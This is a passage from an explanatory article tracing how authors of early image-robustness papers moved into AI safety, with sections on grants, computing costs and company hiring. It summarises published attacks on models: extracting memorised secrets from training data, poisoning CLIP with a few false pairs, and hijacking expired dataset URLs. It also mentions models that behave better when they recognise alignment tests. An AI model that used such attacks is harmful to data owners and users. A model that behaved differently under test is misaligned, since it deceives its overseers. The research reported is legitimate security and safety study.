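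The experiment with natural images counts against a simple version of the reply. Training CLIP on fourteen times as many photographs did not narrow its relative disadvantage on renditions, although the researchers tried only one small architecture. A larger collection seems to help mainly when it includes new kinds of images. The web includes many kinds, so the practical problem has shrunk a lot for ordinary pictures, but less for hospital slides and loan records.

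In the MIT experiments, pretraining on billions of images did little to help a model that was later fitted to biased data, but 64 carefully edited portraits helped a great deal. Making so few portraits takes little effort, though somebody has to notice the bias first.

In language models, greater ability may even create a shift, because a more capable model may be better at recognising alignment tests and may behave better in them than in real use. The note by METR's researchers measured only whether models recognise such tests, not whether they then behave differently, so this remains a risk and not an established failure.

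## All twenty authors of three founding papers, and the pull of grants and company jobs

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Steinhardt ran research groups or founded organisations and explained in public what they were doing, so their careers are easy to follow but may not be typical. The author lists of three early papers give a sample of researchers who weren't chosen for their later success. Two people wrote the ImageNet-C paper, 13 wrote the ImageNet-R paper, and six wrote the study of 204 classifiers by Taori and colleagues. Hendrycks is on two of the lists, so the sample has twenty people.

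### Where the authors went

All twenty were working on the robustness of image classifiers around 2020, so the table gives only their employers for that year.

| Author | 2020 | 2022–2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley | Center for AI Safety; risks of AI | Center for AI Safety; risks of AI |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Oregon State; detecting unfamiliar inputs | – |
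| Steven Basart | Chicago | Center for AI Safety; hazardous knowledge | – |
| Norman Mu | Berkeley | Berkeley; rule-following in language models | xAI until February; safety |
| Saurav Kadavath | Berkeley | Anthropic; what language models know | – |
| Justin Gilmer | Google | Google; stability of training | – |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Berkeley; security and safety of language models | Berkeley; safety of generative AI |
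| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Berkeley; understanding language models | Transluce and Berkeley; overseeing AI systems |
| Rohan Taori | Berkeley | Stanford; instruction-following models | – |
| Achal Dave | Carnegie Mellon | Toyota Research Institute; training data | – |
| Vaishaal Shankar | Berkeley | Apple; training data | – |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google | Google; attacks on language models | Anthropic; attacks and AI safety |
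| Benjamin Recht | Berkeley | Berkeley; statistics and decision-making | – |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Berkeley | Washington; training data | Stanford; training data |
| Frank Wang, Evan Dorundo | Google | – | – |
| Rahul Desai, Tyler Zhu, Samyak Parajuli, Mike Guo | Berkeley | – | – |

A dash marks a position that the count leaves out. It does not mean that the person left no public record.

This count covers the fourteen people with an entry for 2022 to 2024, each counted once under the subject of the papers they led or supervised in those years. Seven worked on the safety or security of AI systems, mostly language models: Hendrycks, Basart, Mu, Kadavath, Song, Steinhardt and Carlini. Dave, Shankar and Schmidt worked on training data, and Gilmer and Taori worked on building or training models. Dietterich was still studying unfamiliar inputs, and Recht had turned to broader questions about statistics.

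Fewer of the fourteen researchers changed employers than changed research subjects. Six stopped working on image robustness but stayed with the same employer. In 2020, twelve of the fourteen were at universities and two were at Google. By the later period, seven were at universities, five at companies and two at the Center for AI Safety.

Seven of the fourteen authors counted work on safety or security, but the six outside the count could change these proportions a lot. Among all twenty, the number could be anything from 7 to 13, or 35% to 65%. Whatever the six did, at least 13 of the 20 left image robustness. The six are also among the less famous authors, which is a problem for a count meant to correct for fame.

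The twenty decisions were not independent either. Thirteen of the twenty wrote one paper together, and Hendrycks, Basart, Song and Steinhardt went on to make ETHICS and MMLU as a team, so one shared decision may account for four of the moves. The author lists are also connected, since Taori and colleagues thank Gilmer and Steinhardt for helpful conversations. The sample also lacks a comparison group. Many people who wrote about computer vision in 2020 may have turned to language models by 2023, whether or not they had studied robustness. The sample therefore shows that leaving was common among these twenty, but not that it was more common than among other researchers.

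### Six less familiar careers

Saurav Kadavath helped make the MATH benchmark at Berkeley in 2021 and was at Anthropic by July 2022. There, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested whether a language model can judge its own answers and predict which questions it will get right, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Models trained to make these predictions did well on familiar kinds of question, but their stated confidence was less reliable under distribution shift, when the kinds of question were new.

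Norman Mu worked on AugMix and ImageNet-R. In 2023, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Mu led a study of whether users could make language models break simple rules. In February 2025 Mu reported a related weakness with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Compliance dropped quickly at around ten rules, even when users asked for nothing harmful. Mu later led a safety team at xAI and announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. xAI lost at least eight people in a few weeks, including two co-founders, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

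Justin Gilmer changed subject while staying at Google. By 2021 he was studying why the training of large networks sometimes becomes unstable and fails. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), which he wrote with Mitchell Wortsman of Schmidt's group and others, shows that researchers can reproduce some of these failures in small models. His best-known result of the period was a mathematical proof he worked on during nights and weekends in late 2022. A family of sets is "union-closed" if combining any two of them gives a set in the family. Mathematicians had conjectured since 1979 that some element must then appear in at least half the sets. Gilmer proved that some element appears in at least 1% of them, the first fixed percentage anyone had established, and other mathematicians raised it to 38% within days. He had not worked seriously on mathematics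 since 2015, as Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets* (2023) reports.

Dawn Song, a computer-security specialist, stayed at Berkeley while the systems she studied changed. In 2023 she was one of the authors of DecodingTrust, a set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that covers adversarial attacks and unfamiliar inputs alongside privacy, bias and other problems. A later postdoctoral researcher in her group works on the safety and reliability of generative AI, according to MATS's *Xuandong Zhao*. (MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.)

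Achal Dave came to robustness research from work on video. While he was at Carnegie Mellon, he and Shankar helped build tests that compare a classifier's predictions on neighbouring video frames. Like Schmidt and Shankar, he then moved into research on training data, and by 2024 he was at the Toyota Research Institute.

Benjamin Recht was already an established professor when he built ImageNetV2, and he stayed at Berkeley. He wrote *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook with a chapter on datasets and benchmarks, with Moritz Hardt, and has since written regularly about statistics and decision-making. He is still interested in what people can learn from a test score, the question behind ImageNetV2, but he did not join the work on language-model safety or the dataset competitions.

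### Nicholas Carlini and the security of language models

For Carlini, the 2020 study of classifiers was closer to a detour from his security work, though he seems to be the clearest example of someone going from effective robustness to AI safety. He writes on his website that he works between machine learning and computer security, and that he mostly develops attacks. In the 2020 study, Taori and colleagues worried that readers would take their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial attacks, and wrote that they did not intend this because adversarial examples are "a genuine security problem".

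Carlini had begun to attack language models two years earlier. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), he, Song and others planted invented secrets, such as a random nine-digit number, in a model's training text. They then estimated where the secret would rank among all numbers of that length if one sorted them by how likely the model was to write them. They called the result the secret's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\mathrm{rank}(s)$$

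Here $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets and $\mathrm{rank}(s)$ is the position of the real one. If the planted number ranks first among a billion, its exposure is about 30, and an attacker could extract it from the model. If it ranks halfway down, its exposure is 1, about what would be expected if the model had never seen it.

In late 2020, Carlini and others did the same to a real model. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that it seemed to have memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them were copied from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details.

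Carlini also studied CLIP, asking what an attacker could do with the open web data that Schmidt and his colleagues saw as the source of its robustness. In 2021 he and Andreas Terzis showed that three false image-text pairs among three million could make a CLIP-style model mislabel a chosen picture. Two years later, he and others pointed out that LAION's datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which had expired, so anyone who bought those addresses could replace the images. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of a 400-million-pair LAION dataset this way would have cost about $60.

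Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, before Google merged it into DeepMind. He gave his reasons for leaving in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), an edited version of a document he had sent to colleagues. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not read like press releases or legal documents. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these views, that approval of papers had become much harder to get, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules.

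He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new security non-profit for which he had possible funders, and, briefly, a university post. He says he chose Anthropic mainly because a company training large models would let him influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and that it would be easier to leave a company than students or donors. He had talked to people at Anthropic for more than twenty hours and believed they would let him publish, though he admitted he had received some special treatment. He promised to stay only a year, and he warned readers never to trust a company completely.

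Carlini's post is unusually good evidence because he wrote it at the time of the move, named the alternatives and criticised an employer he had just left. But he kept the details of his complaints private, and he could not yet know how Anthropic would treat him. He also explains a change of employer, not of subject. He did not then expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, so a belief that it was close cannot have driven the decision, although he said he would reconsider if that changed.

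He stayed longer than the promised year. In 2026 Willison, a software developer who writes a blog about AI, relayed a report that Carlini and two Anthropic colleagues were to meet the US Commerce Department. His subjects have also broadened beyond people who attack models, the focus of his earlier work. MATS's page *Nicholas Carlini* lists "scheming and deception" and "control", which means keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its operators.

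### Grants for robustness and for AI safety

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Some of its awards also appear on the site of their foundation, Good Ventures. Several of Open Philanthropy's early awards paid people to study robustness, even though it is the most obvious funder to look at if grants drew researchers into AI safety.

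In December 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt's students at Berkeley to work on robustness, value learning and other subjects, according to a copy of the notice in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The recommendation came half a year before ImageNet-R and eight months before ETHICS, so it preceded his group's first work on language models and may have helped that work. But the grant also covered robustness, the group's older subject, and Steinhardt had been writing about AI safety since 2016.

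Other grants funded adversarial robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy gave $330,000 over three years for Song's research and $87,829 for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral work at Berkeley. Cihang Xie received $265,000 in January 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* records another $114,000 for two of Xie's graduate students two years later.

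Only one of these robustness awards explicitly covers the wider problem of unfamiliar data. Robin Jia received that award, worth $320,000, in August 2021 for work on both attacks and "out-of-distribution generalization", according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Researchers could thus get funding for robustness by describing it as safety work, and Raghunathan did keep working on the subject. But more of the money went to work on attacks than to work on natural shifts, so the makers of test sets like ImageNetV2 had less to gain.

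Hendrycks's organisation received much larger sums, most of them later. Open Philanthropy made him an AI fellow in 2020, the year of ETHICS and MMLU, so he had some of its support while he was changing subject. The fellowship funded doctoral students, not particular projects. Open Philanthropy's first large award to the Center for AI Safety was $5,160,000 in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. By then Hendrycks had published his 2021 agenda, written openly about existential risk and founded the centre.

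So the large grants came after he changed subject but before WMDP, whose questions cost more than $200,000, about 4% of that first award. A university group could hardly have spent that much on one multiple-choice test. By late 2023 the centre had more than a dozen employees, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety two further awards for general support and one for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, bringing the total to about $12.5 million. The last award, $1,866,559, was an "exit grant" to cover roughly a year of running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. WMDP appeared within that year, but Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test appeared after it, so the centre evidently found other money and kept working on the same subject.

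The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much university research, joined later still, in February 2023. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) programme, run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events, and ways to monitor those systems for anomalies. Both were headings in Hendrycks's 2021 agenda. NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better standard accuracy, a condition that resembles both effective robustness and the 2022 rule against capabilities externalities. The researchers had published these ideas before NSF offered money for them, but that doesn't prove NSF took its terms from their texts, since engineers have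 long worried about rare events.

The programme is also evidence against the idea that funders paid people to abandon distribution shift. Its definition of safety included "safe generalization in unseen domains", which is close to a description of WILDS. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so it cannot have drawn anyone into the work that Carlini and Song were doing.

### The cost of computing

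In 2018 fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, trained an ImageNet classifier in 18 minutes on 128 rented graphics processors for about $40. That is some 38 GPU-hours. OpenAI's largest ResNet version of CLIP needed 592 processors of the same type for 18 days:

$$592 \times 18 \times 24 = 255{,}744 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

This is about 6,700 times as much. fast.ai was trying to set a speed record, and an ordinary ImageNet run took several times longer, but even compared with an ordinary run the ratio is more than a thousand. A doctoral student in 2019 could test a new augmentation method on ImageNet many times, but nobody at a university could test twenty ways of training CLIP at full size.

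Testing finished models took much less computing than training them. The study of 204 classifiers used a billion predictions, but other people had already trained the models. Running the open models in HELM took less than a tenth as many GPU-hours as training CLIP. Hendrycks's exams needed people to write or collect questions, but very little computing. Training at DataComp's smallest scale takes about a tenth of the GPU-hours of fast.ai's record run. The amount of computing needed for pretraining therefore helps explain why so many of these researchers turned to evaluation and dataset curation instead of competing with OpenAI to train the best model.

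But cost does not explain well why researchers left distribution shift. The researchers in Tübingen and at MIT had the same problem and kept studying shifts by training small CLIP models or fine-tuning models that others had released. Weight averaging also took little compute. Gilmer chose to study small models even though Google could afford very large training runs. In *Small-scale proxies*, he and his co-authors hoped that such work would let people without large resources do research useful for large runs.

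### Company jobs

If companies drew people away from robustness, hiring should come before the change of subject. For the people in the sample who took jobs at companies after 2020, the dates are:

| Person | Earlier work on the later subject | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath | MATH benchmark, 2021 | Anthropic, by July 2022 |
| Shankar | CLIP's training data, 2022 | Apple, by 2024 |
| Dave | CLIP's training data, 2022 | Toyota Research Institute, by 2024 |
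| Schmidt | CLIP's training data, 2022 | Anthropic, by 2024, on leave from Washington |
| Carlini | Secrets in language models, 2018 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
| Mu | Rule-following in language models, 2023 | xAI, until February 2026 |

Kadavath, Schmidt, Carlini and Mu clearly took up the new subject before they joined. The order is less certain for Shankar and Dave, because the dates show only that they had joined by 2024. Alexander Pan, who led WMDP's author list with Nathaniel Li, is outside the sample but fits the same pattern. He studied misspecified rewards and hazardous knowledge as Steinhardt's student before joining xAI, where he says he now works on safety while finishing his doctorate.

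This test is weaker than it looks because companies hire people for what they can already do. Even if jobs were the real attraction, the change of subject would usually come before the job. A student who expected companies to want language-model researchers had a reason to become one before applying. None of the six is known to have given this reason, but few people would do so in writing.

Company pay was a large attraction. Anthropic advertised a job as *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* at $315,000 to $560,000 a year plus equity. The bottom of that range is about what Song and Jia each received from Open Philanthropy for three years of research. A grant mainly pays for students and equipment rather than the professor, so it is not a direct alternative to a salary, but the comparison suggests how little a funder could do to keep someone at a university.

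Open Philanthropy also lost people to companies. Catherine Olsson helped investigate its grants to Song and Xie, and by July 2022 she was at Anthropic and had co-authored a paper with Kadavath.

Competition for researchers later became fiercer. Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. According to the same article, Barret Zoph, a co-author of AugMix, had left the company Thinking Machines in January, returned to OpenAI and was already leaving again. Offers on this scale came too late to explain why Hendrycks and Steinhardt were testing language models in 2020, or why Schmidt's group was building datasets in 2022.

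Some researchers also leave because of what a company is building. In September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks described in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* how Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Carlini had joined the company eighteen months earlier to make models safer from the inside.
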